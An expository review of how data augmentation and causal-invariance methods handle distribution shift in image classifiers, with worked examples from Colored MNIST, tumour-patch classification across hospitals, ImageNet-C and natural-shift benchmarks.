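# Data augmentation for distribution shift: how artificial changes mislead models, and what causal-invariance methods offer instead

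## Distribution shift, data augmentation and causal features

Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a model's training data and the data it is later used on come from the same probability distribution. A difference between the two distributions is called *distribution shift*, and it is common in practice. For example, a model that did well in development can start to make errors when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife survey moves its cameras to a different forest.

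Engineers have long dealt with distribution shift through *data augmentation*. They add altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated or recoloured ones, in the hope that the model will cope with more varied data. Other researchers draw on the theory of causation. They look for features whose relation to the answer stays the same wherever the data come from, and use only those to make predictions. Both approaches have critics, some of whom doubt that either improves much on ordinary training with all the available data.

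### A tumour classifier changes hospital

Suppose a team collects slides from a few hospitals to build a program that detects tumour in small squares of lymph-node tissue. Each hospital is a *domain*, a source of data with its own distribution, because patients, scanners and staining differ between hospitals. The literature often uses "environment" interchangeably with "domain", as *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes.

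*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, includes this experiment on tissue from five hospitals. The classifier was right on 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital that supplied none. The second figure is the *out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy*, meaning accuracy on domains absent from training. Half of the patches contained tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and at the new hospital the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The size of the drop is uncertain. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, and because the two figures come from different slides, part of the gap may only mean that the new hospital's slides are harder to read.

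The training method was standard *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the data from all the training hospitals and adjusts the model to make the average error as small as possible. ERM doesn't distinguish good reasons for a correct answer from bad ones, so the trained model will use a certain shade of purple if that lowers the average error.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, describe a case where one institution contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones. The shade of purple in the first institution's stain then predicts cancer in the training data, but may predict nothing at a third hospital. A link that holds in the training data but not in general is called a *spurious correlation*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the usual textbook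 example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow at the beach.

Large pretrained models have not removed the problem. Grisi and colleagues examined 20 pathology foundation models, which developers train on large collections of unlabelled slides for others to adapt. A simple nearest-neighbour rule applied to a model's internal representation of a patch identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 91% to 100%, and the presence of tumour with 93% to 99%. Hospital information in the representation need not do harm by itself, but it becomes a problem when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied the strength of that correlation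 and found that the accuracy of most slide classifiers fell as the correlation grew stronger.

Augmentation is one way to weaken the association. The team could copy each patch several times, randomly shift the colours of every copy, keep the original label and train on the enlarged set. The label must still be correct after the change, which is plausible for a slight colour shift but false for a blur heavy enough to hide the cells. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) therefore say in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that augmentation requires domain knowledge about which changes preserve an example's meaning.

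### Two kinds of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) names two kinds of distribution shift. In *diversity shift*, new values of a feature appear, as when a hospital uses a stain found on no training slide. In *correlation shift*, the values are familiar but their link to the label has changed, as when a familiar stain is no longer associated with cancer.

They also proposed a measure for each. Here, p is the training distribution, q is the test distribution, y is a label, and z is a value of a feature that does not determine the label.

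- Diversity shift is half the sum of |p(z) − q(z)| over the values z that occur on one side only.
- Correlation shift concerns the values that occur on both sides. For each one, add up |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| over the labels and multiply by √(p(z) · q(z)), so that rare values count for little. Half the total is the correlation shift.

For continuous features, the sums over z become integrals. Both measures range from 0 to 1. If stain is the only such feature, and every slide from the new hospital has a shade that no training slide had, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

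When Ye and colleagues estimated the two quantities on existing datasets, they found that most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. The hospital data had mainly diversity shift. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet photograph collection, looks almost the same as the original to people, yet they estimated a noticeable correlation shift between the two. The distinction matters in practice because most of the specialised training methods they compared beat ERM on at most one kind of shift.

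Older work uses the term *covariate shift* for a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input unchanged. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both a feature and the label. In the malignant-and-benign case, that variable is the hospital, which determines the stain and, through the patients it admits, how often a slide shows cancer.

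### Causes and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a precise way to write down such a story. It has an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and independent random noise. In a rough model of the slides, the hospital affects which patients arrive, and so which tissue reaches the laboratory. The hospital also sets the stain. Tissue and stain together produce the image, and the tissue alone determines the label, since a pathologist judges the cells.

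An *intervention* replaces the equations of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. If the laboratory changes its dye, the stain equation changes, but the tissue and the pathologist's verdict stay the same. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to show how intervention differs from observation. While the machine works, the gauge is good evidence of the pressure in the boiler. If someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the boiler pressure doesn't change, because the reading is an effect of the pressure, and the gauge is no longer evidence of it.

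Direct causes are more reliable predictors. Their relation to the label stays the same under any intervention except one on the label's own equation, because other interventions don't change how the causes produce the label. A model that uses only the tissue should therefore still work after a change of dye, provided that the assumed causal structure is correct. But Kaddour and colleagues warn that standard assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, may be impossible to verify from data alone.

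How the labels were produced also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture is a cause of the label, and ordinary training has a good chance of finding a stable relation. If the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, both are effects of the disease, and the relation between them may change from place to place.

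### The invariance condition

One can state the aim without drawing a causal model at all. Let Y be the label. A set of features is *invariant* when

**P(Y | features) is the same in every domain.**

In other words, among cases with the same feature values, each label has the same frequency in every domain. A feature that fails this condition is called *variant*. Arjovsky and colleagues compare only the average of Y, not its whole distribution, and only at feature values that the domains share. For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, the two conditions are equivalent at those values.

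The condition does not restrict how common each feature value is, so advanced tumours may be twice as common at one hospital as at another without violating it. It also does not guarantee a useful predictor. If cancer is equally common in every domain, a model that gives every patient the same probability of cancer is invariant but useless for diagnosis. Finally, the condition must hold in every domain, but researchers can check it only in the domains they have data from and must make assumptions about the rest.

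### A digit with a shape and a colour

Tissue images have too many features for easy arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues built a much simpler task, Colored MNIST, from a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. Flipping a random 25% of these labels gives the final labels, which the model has to predict. Each image also gets a colour code, which is a copy of its final label, flipped with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Digits with code 1 are red, and those with code 0 are green.

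The shape influences the label, and the label influences the colour. The domains differ only by an intervention on the colour equation. The label agrees with the shape 75% of the time in every domain. It agrees with the colour 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% of the time in the test domain.

Suppose one rule uses only the shape and predicts 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and another uses only the colour and predicts 1 for red. The training domains are the same size (30,000 images each in the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes), so the colour rule's pooled accuracy is (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%.

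| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Pooled training data | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Shape meets the invariance condition because, given a digit from 5 to 9, the probability of label 1 is 75% in all three domains. Colour does not meet it. If the two labels are about equally common, the probability of label 1 given red is 90% and 80% in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. On the measures of Ye and colleagues, colour has no diversity shift between the pooled training data and the test domain, since red and green occur in both, but it has a correlation shift of 0.75. For each colour, the probabilities of the two labels change by 0.75 each, or 1.5 together. Weighting each colour by ½ and adding the results gives 1.5, and the correlation shift is half of that.

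Using both features gives no higher accuracy than using colour alone. In the pooled data, shape predicts the label correctly with odds of 3 to 1, and colour does so with odds of 85 to 15, or nearly 6 to 1. When the two disagree, the label predicted by colour is more likely to be correct, so the most accurate rule using both features always follows colour and scores 85%. Testing on held-out images from the training domains would not reveal that relying on colour is a mistake, because colour scores 85% on those as well.

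Real networks score close to these calculated values. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments, a network trained by ERM scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% at test. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed about 85% on the pooled data, so the network had presumably memorised some individual training images. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.5% on the training domains and 73.0% at test, close to the ideal 75%.

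The construction favours shape by design, because colour's link to the label reverses at test. If colour had agreed with the label in more than 75% of the test images, the colour rule would have been more accurate on them than the shape rule. How much a model gains by ignoring a variant feature therefore depends on the domains where it is used. Koh and colleagues consider synthetic shifts like this one useful for systematic study, but say that they do not generally reflect the shifts likely to arise in practice.

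### The disagreement

Researchers give four kinds of advice about such cases. The first is to train on a broad assortment of random rotations, blurs and distortions, in the expectation that a model that copes with these will also cope with unforeseen changes. On the coloured digits, though, rotation leaves colour agreeing with the label 85% of the time. The second is to choose augmentations using knowledge of the problem. Somebody who suspects the colour can repaint each digit red or green by coin toss, after which colour agrees with the label half the time and only shape is worth using. The third, favoured by advocates of invariance, is to learn from differences between the domains. Colour's agreement with the label moves from 90% to 80% between domains while shape's stays at 75%, so the model should drop colour. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on these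 digits, follows this reasoning. The fourth is to train on all the data with ERM. Koh and colleagues found that three specialised methods, including invariant risk minimisation, generally failed to improve on ERM under realistic shifts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, trained 1,330 models and found ERM highly competitive when combined with augmentation and a suitable pretrained model, though specialised methods still helped against particular kinds of shift.

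## The case for broad, random augmentation

Nobody can list in advance all the ways new data will differ from the training data, so advocates of broad augmentation advise varying the training images in as many ways as possible. The team with the tumour classifier would tilt, stretch, darken and sharpen its patches at random, without trying to work out how the next hospital's scanner alters images.

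### RandAugment and AugMix

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the choice of augmentations to two numbers, N and M. Earlier methods such as AutoAugment searched roughly 10³² combinations of operations for the best one. RandAugment uses a fixed list of 14 operations, including rotation, shearing, sideways shifts, brightness and contrast changes, and one that leaves the image unchanged. For each training image, the program draws N operations, each with probability 1/14, and applies them one after another at the same strength, M. With N = 2, there are 14² = 196 possible sequences. An engineer tries a few values of N and M and keeps the pair that does best on held-out data.

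The reason for this simplification was that learned policies seemed to help mainly by making the examples more diverse, so the exact choice of operations should matter little. RandAugment did match AutoAugment on ImageNet, with both raising the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.3% to 77.6%. The test photographs came from the same distribution as the training data, so these figures don't measure performance under distribution shift. The strength of the distortions, M, did matter, and the best value was higher for larger networks and larger training sets. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that heavy distortion of a small dataset may leave too little signal to learn from.

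A long chain of random operations can ruin an image. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by averaging several altered versions of the image with the original.

1. Build three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths. One chain might be a small rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original, and average the three results pixel by pixel with random weights that add up to 1.
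3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend: m × original + (1 − m) × average.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second altered copy.
5. Run the model on the original and on both copies, and train it to get the original right and to give similar predictions for all three.

The last step uses this loss:

**L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)**

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the model assigns to the original and the two copies, L is the usual classification loss, y is the label and λ is a weight. JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. It is the average of KL(p‖M) = Σ p · log(p/M) over the three sets of probabilities, where M is their mean and the sum runs over the classes. If the model gives tumour a probability of 0.9 on the original and the first copy but 0.6 on the second, the mean is 0.8, the three KL terms are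 about 0.037, 0.037 and 0.105, and JS is about 0.06. JS would be zero if all three predictions were the same. L compares the label only with the prediction for the original, so the copies affect training only through the disagreement term.

### Why variety might help

One reason to use broad, random augmentation is that it helps with diversity shift, where test data contain feature values absent from training. Random changes of brightness, angle or sharpness widen the range of values in training, so fewer of the values in the test data are new.

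Variety also makes memorising harder, because a random mixture of chains almost never produces the same alteration twice. In earlier experiments that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, networks trained on one kind of distortion tended to memorise it and gained little against others.

They tested this on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test set with 15 simulated corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The usual score is the *mean corruption error*, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. To make the test fair, they removed the AugMix operations that overlap with the corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

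AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 68.4 and improved results on all 15 corruptions. The network's error on clean photographs also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Random chains of the same operations, without the mixing or the disagreement term, lowered the score only to 76.1. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar test with small images in ten classes, another network's error was 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% with random chains and 11.2% with full AugMix. Variety alone thus accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain on the small images but little more than a third on ImageNet, with the rest coming from mixing and the disagreement term.

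Memorised patterns are a problem outside images too. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, examined a common dataset of network attacks. Searching for three consecutive packets of lengths 60, 182 and 60 found 88.6% of the botnet traffic, with a precision of 93.3%, but one lost packet would break that pattern. Their augmentation joins the slowly varying part of one traffic sequence to the rapidly varying part of another, which disturbs such details and keeps the overall trend. They report better detection on out-of-distribution traffic than with other augmentations. The method does use some knowledge of real networks, because it first simulates variations typical of them.

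### Texture and style transfer

A third argument is that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture rather than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

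Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. But noise, snow and rain easily disturb texture and leave an object's outline fairly intact, so a model that relies on shape should be more robust.

To test this, they used *style transfer*, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. A lemur's outline mostly survived, but its fur no longer helped predict the label. On these restyled images, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy dropped to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Joint training on restyled and ordinary photographs lowered the ImageNet-C score from 76.7 to 69.3 and gave strong improvements on 13 of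 the 15 corruptions. In a separate test, the network trained only on restyled images was less accurate on blurred images than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues think the sharp edges in paintings may be responsible.

The researchers picked the paintings at random, but they chose to overwrite texture because they suspected that models relied on it. So this success is only partly evidence that augmentation works even when no one knows which cue to remove.

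### DeepAugment and artistic renditions

Critics objected that simulated corruptions might have little to do with real shifts, and this is sometimes true. In response, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced new test sets of natural images and a new augmentation, DeepAugment.

DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through a neural network that outputs images, such as one built for image compression, and randomly altering the network as it runs. It sets some weights to zero, flips the sign of others or disturbs the intermediate results. The photographs remain recognisable, but the distortions would be hard to write as a formula. Training then uses both the clean and the distorted photographs.

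One of the new test sets, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The people who assembled ImageNet were told to accept only photographs. Another contains Google StreetView pictures of storefronts, and the task is to name the type of business. The training pictures came from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and one set of test pictures came from France. The table gives error rates in per cent for a ResNet-50.

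| Training | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, no shift | Storefronts, older camera | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 56.7 |
| With style transfer | 58.5 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 59.3 |
| With AugMix | 58.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 55.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 57.8 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 59.1 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together brought the ImageNet-R error down to 53.2%. This is good evidence for the broad approach, because neither method was designed to imitate the embroidery or tattoos in that dataset. The combination also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points, more than pretraining on roughly a thousand times as much labelled data did. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 photographs with real blur.

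On the storefront images, however, the error roughly doubled in France whatever the augmentation, and style transfer and DeepAugment made it worse. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ in architecture and design, and that random distortions of texture do not imitate those differences. They also tested clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and occlusion, and found hardly any improvement beyond what better accuracy on unshifted images would explain.

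Other remedies could match augmentation on the renditions. A larger network, ResNet-152, had an error of 58.7% without any of these augmentations. Pretraining another network on about a billion Instagram images cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has many drawings and toys, however, so the test may hardly have been a shift for that network.

### Stronger changes, with the worst ones rejected

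The experiments so far used training data from one main source. A harder test is to train on several domains and predict in another. In *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues did this on five image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. ERM with only mild augmentation (flips, crops and slight colour changes) averaged 64.2% OOD accuracy, and RandAugment averaged 64.3%. Choosing an operation and its strength uniformly at random gave 64.7%, and widening the range of strengths gave 65.0%.

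Very strong changes sometimes destroy the object in the picture, so they added a rule for rejecting them. For each image, the program makes a mild version and a strong version and gives each a score. In one variant, the score is

**R = (1 − λ) · (loss of the current model) − λ · (loss of an averaged model),**

where the averaged model is a running average of the current model's past weights. The program trains on the strong version if its score is at least as high as that of the mild one. Take λ = 0.5, and suppose the mild version has losses of 0.3 and 0.2, for a score of 0.05. A strong version with losses of 1.5 and 0.8 scores 0.35 and stays in, because it is difficult for the current model but the steadier average still copes. If the change has wiped out the object, the losses might be 3.0 and 3.1. The score is then −0.05, and the program uses the mild version.

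This rule raised the average only from 65.0% to 65.2%. A further variant reached 67.0%, but it also used the averaged model as the final classifier. The ERM baseline lacked this step, which often makes models more robust by itself. The rule looks more useful on wildlife-camera pictures from new locations. RandAugment had lowered accuracy there from 47.8% to 44.7%, and the two variants with rejection alone reached 48.7% and 49.3%.

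In their results, the widest range of augmentation strengths scored slightly lower than the narrower one on new images from the training domains (84.0% against 84.4%), although it scored slightly higher on new domains. The differences are small, but an engineer who tunes the strength on held-out training data, as the RandAugment recipe suggests, may choose changes that are too mild for the shift to come.

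Liu and colleagues show how much the benefit varies between real shifts. On the tumour patches, RandAugment-style changes raised ERM's accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, but both figures had a standard deviation of about 7 points across runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On satellite images, accuracy in the region where the model did worst was 34.8% with and without augmentation. For animals at new camera locations, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) went from 32.0 to 32.2. Staining and scanning mostly affect colour and sharpness, which these operations can vary, but the operations cannot reproduce the differences between European and African towns or between one forest and another.

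### Generated images

Text-to-image generators can make these larger changes. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to edit training images with short prompts such as "a sketch of an elephant". They trained a ResNet-50 on one domain at a time, tested it on the others and averaged the accuracy over four benchmarks. ERM reached 54.8%, RandAugment 55.4%, AugMix 55.6% and the best conventional augmentation 55.9%. Adding the edited images to the training data gave 60.8% to 61.2%, depending on how they wrote the prompts.

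The prompts named the test domains, which gives away the coming shift, so they repeated the experiment on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, without generating any images in the style of the test domain. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, compared with 62.0% for ERM. This is probably the best evidence in their paper that variety itself helps, since other styles worked nearly as well as the right one. The effect varied with the training domain, though. Leaving out the test style lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the model was trained on photographs and raised it by about 7 when it was trained on sketches.

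A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of web images that very likely included pictures similar to those in the tests. When Yuan and colleagues retrieved matching pictures from that collection and trained on them, they got the best results on one benchmark and close to the best on PACS, though generating images from text did better on the other two. Some of the advantage over RandAugment must therefore come from the additional data rather than the editing.

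### Random changes and a misleading colour

In most of these tests, the difficulty came from unfamiliar images. The coloured digits have a correlation shift instead. In their pooled training data, the misleading colour matches the label 85% of the time, while shape matches it 75% of the time.

Suppose somebody repaints a fraction r of the training images red or green by coin toss. Colour then agrees with the label in a fraction

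**0.85 · (1 − r) + 0.5 · r = 0.85 − 0.35r**

of the images. This falls below 0.75 once r exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. From then on, the most accurate rule follows shape whenever the two cues disagree, and it scores 75% in the test domain as well. Colour still affects how confident the best prediction should be, until r reaches 1 and colour carries no information at all.

Rotation leaves the colour cue intact, so the most accurate rule still relies on colour no matter how many rotated copies are added. RandAugment would not help either, since none of its 14 operations turns a red digit green.

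Yuan and colleagues also found, using real photographs, that conventional augmentations reduced a model's reliance on a misleading cue mainly when they happened to alter that cue. PixMix, which changes the texture of images by blending them with fractals, was the best conventional method on average in their tests on new domains. But on portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender, it left the model more biased than ERM did.

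Cropping an image or shifting its colours usually leaves the main object against the same background, such as a bird in front of a lake. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out the main object in each training image and used a generator to create four new backgrounds around it. They tested this on Waterbirds, where most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.5%, against 70.8% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

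The new backgrounds were only part of the cause. The method also used background labels, and another training method that uses such labels to focus on the worst group scored 91.6% without any generated images. When Yadav and colleagues left out the stage that teaches the network to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds, their score fell to 89.6%. On a second dataset, MetaShift, the full method had a clearer lead over the worst-group method, at 81.7% to 67.1%. For both datasets, Yadav and colleagues knew beforehand that the background was the misleading feature and randomised it.

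## How artificial changes mislead a model

Unlike Yadav and colleagues, people who use augmentation often don't know which features will mislead their model, and the changes they choose can be useless or harmful. The changes may not resemble the actual shift, or may damage the features that indicate the label. They may also introduce a new false cue, or vary so few features that the model learns to ignore other useful ones.

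### Changes unlike the real shift

Training a network on one distortion can leave it no better at handling another that looks much the same to people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories. The networks consistently beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel.

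Adding more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two more networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise, and they did well on those distortions. On the missing noise, their accuracy was 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

These experiments used very strong noise, and later work found that training with weaker noise does improve accuracy on other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and tuning the noise level. On the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. Drawing the level at random from five lower values gave 45.2%, so the strength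 of the noise also mattered.

Rusak and colleagues also trained a small network to generate the noise that would most confuse the classifier. When they let this noise form patterns across neighbouring pixels, the classifier became better at recognising objects in simulated snow. They attributed the improvement to the patterns' resemblance to snow.

#### Resemblance between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured such resemblances. Let f(t) be the average change that a transformation t makes to the features a trained network computes from an image. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

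**the smallest value of ‖f(a) − F‖ over many sampled augmentations a,**

where F is the average of f over samples of the corruption. The distance is small if even one of the sampled augmentations has nearly the same effect as the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues used the closest sample rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. They trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

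They then formed all 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations and trained models on small images with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption tended to do better on it. A scheme can be close to a corruption by accident. None of the nine operations blurs an image, but overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, and schemes that did this improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, while schemes that changed only the colours did not.

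Similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions weakens some of the evidence for broad augmentation. AugMix excludes operations that also appear in ImageNet-C, but similar ones can remain. For example, Rusak and colleagues point out that reducing the number of colour levels, which AugMix does, looks similar to JPEG compression, an ImageNet-C corruption.

Mintun and colleagues built a new test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, to see how much depended on resemblance. They adjusted the strengths so that the two tests would be about equally hard for a network with standard training. The table gives plain error rates in per cent for a ResNet-50.

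| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AugMix lowered it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new corruptions, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment lowered it by 17.1 and 9.4. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture, did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions, which suggests that the new test is not simply harder.

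These figures partly support broad augmentation. The broader schemes retained more of their benefit than Patch Gaussian did, probably because a wide range of changes is more likely to include something close to an unforeseen corruption. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many operations unlike a corruption did little harm as long as a similar one was present. However, the averages combine very different results for individual corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one kind of striped noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

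#### Natural shifts

Software produced all of these corruptions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to such changes carries over to unmodified photographs from new sources. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including simulated corruptions, newly collected photographs and video frames.

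A model with higher accuracy on the original test usually has higher accuracy on a shifted one too, so a raw comparison can mistake a generally better model for a more robust one. Taori and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they call *effective robustness*:

**ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the model's score on the original test.**

The expected value comes from a curve fitted to the scores of 78 models without special robustness training. Suppose such models typically score 66% on the new photographs when they score 78% on the original test. An augmented model that scores 78% on the original test and 67% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 1 percentage point.

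Among the other models, effective robustness to simulated corruptions explained only about 6% of the variance (a correlation of 0.24) in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the newer collection of similar-looking photographs. Most special training methods, including augmentation, gave little or no benefit on the natural shifts.

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but the improvement was small and unreliable. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had slightly negative effective robustness. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pathology models under simulated changes to pixels and stains. Robustness depended mainly on architecture and the diversity of the pretraining data, and models with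 a billion parameters or more did no better than mid-sized ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion, citing their results on paintings, toys and other renditions. Taori and colleagues later applied their own measure to those images and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues also questioned ImageNet-V2 as a test. They cited an estimate that the usual drop in accuracy of 11 to 14 points shrinks to 3.6 after correcting for statistical biases in how its makers selected the photographs. If that estimate is right, ImageNet-V2 contains little real shift for augmentation to help with.

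Mintun and colleagues suggest that the disagreement could arise because the augmentations resemble some shifts more than others. Paintings and embroidery differ from photographs largely in texture, which DeepAugment and AugMix also alter. The photographs in ImageNet-V2 don't differ from those in ImageNet in any such obvious way.

More recent results fit this explanation fairly well. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared performance on artificially corrupted pictures with performance on real pictures taken at night and in bad weather. The overall correlation was 0.76, much higher than the figure from Taori and colleagues, but it varied with the condition:

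| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so the name of an augmentation is a poor guide to what it prepares a model for. Agnihotri and colleagues calculated the overall correlation from raw scores, without subtracting the score expected from each model's performance on ordinary pictures. Part of the correlation may therefore only show that better models are better in all conditions.

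In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), however, three ways of training a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. This is weak evidence, because the ImageNet-C results for two of the three come from a single training run each.

### Changes that alter the label or erase the signal

When a random crop misses the few tumour cells in a patch, the training set gains an image of healthy tissue labelled "tumour".

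*Random resized crop*, the most widely used augmentation for photographs, cuts out a random rectangle and resizes it to a standard size. At the usual setting, the rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the picture. If the picture and the crop are both square, the sides of a crop that small are 28% as long as the picture's.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that strong cropping improves average accuracy on ImageNet but can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%, according to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024). *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) had reported similar losses. Random cropping lowered accuracy on about 12% of classes compared with always using the centre of the picture. Accuracy fell by 22 points on cassette players and 14 on academic gowns, and the names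 of the harmed classes showed no obvious pattern.

The exact size of these effects depends on how the experimenter crops the images. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) follows up on the work of Balestriero and colleagues but uses its own version of their cropping procedure, noting that their text did not define it clearly.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that most of the harmed classes were ambiguous, often appeared together with another class, or differed from another class only in fine details. ImageNet gives each picture one label even when several would be reasonable, so a model can be marked wrong for a sensible answer. The researchers therefore rescored the models using labels that accept any plausible answer.

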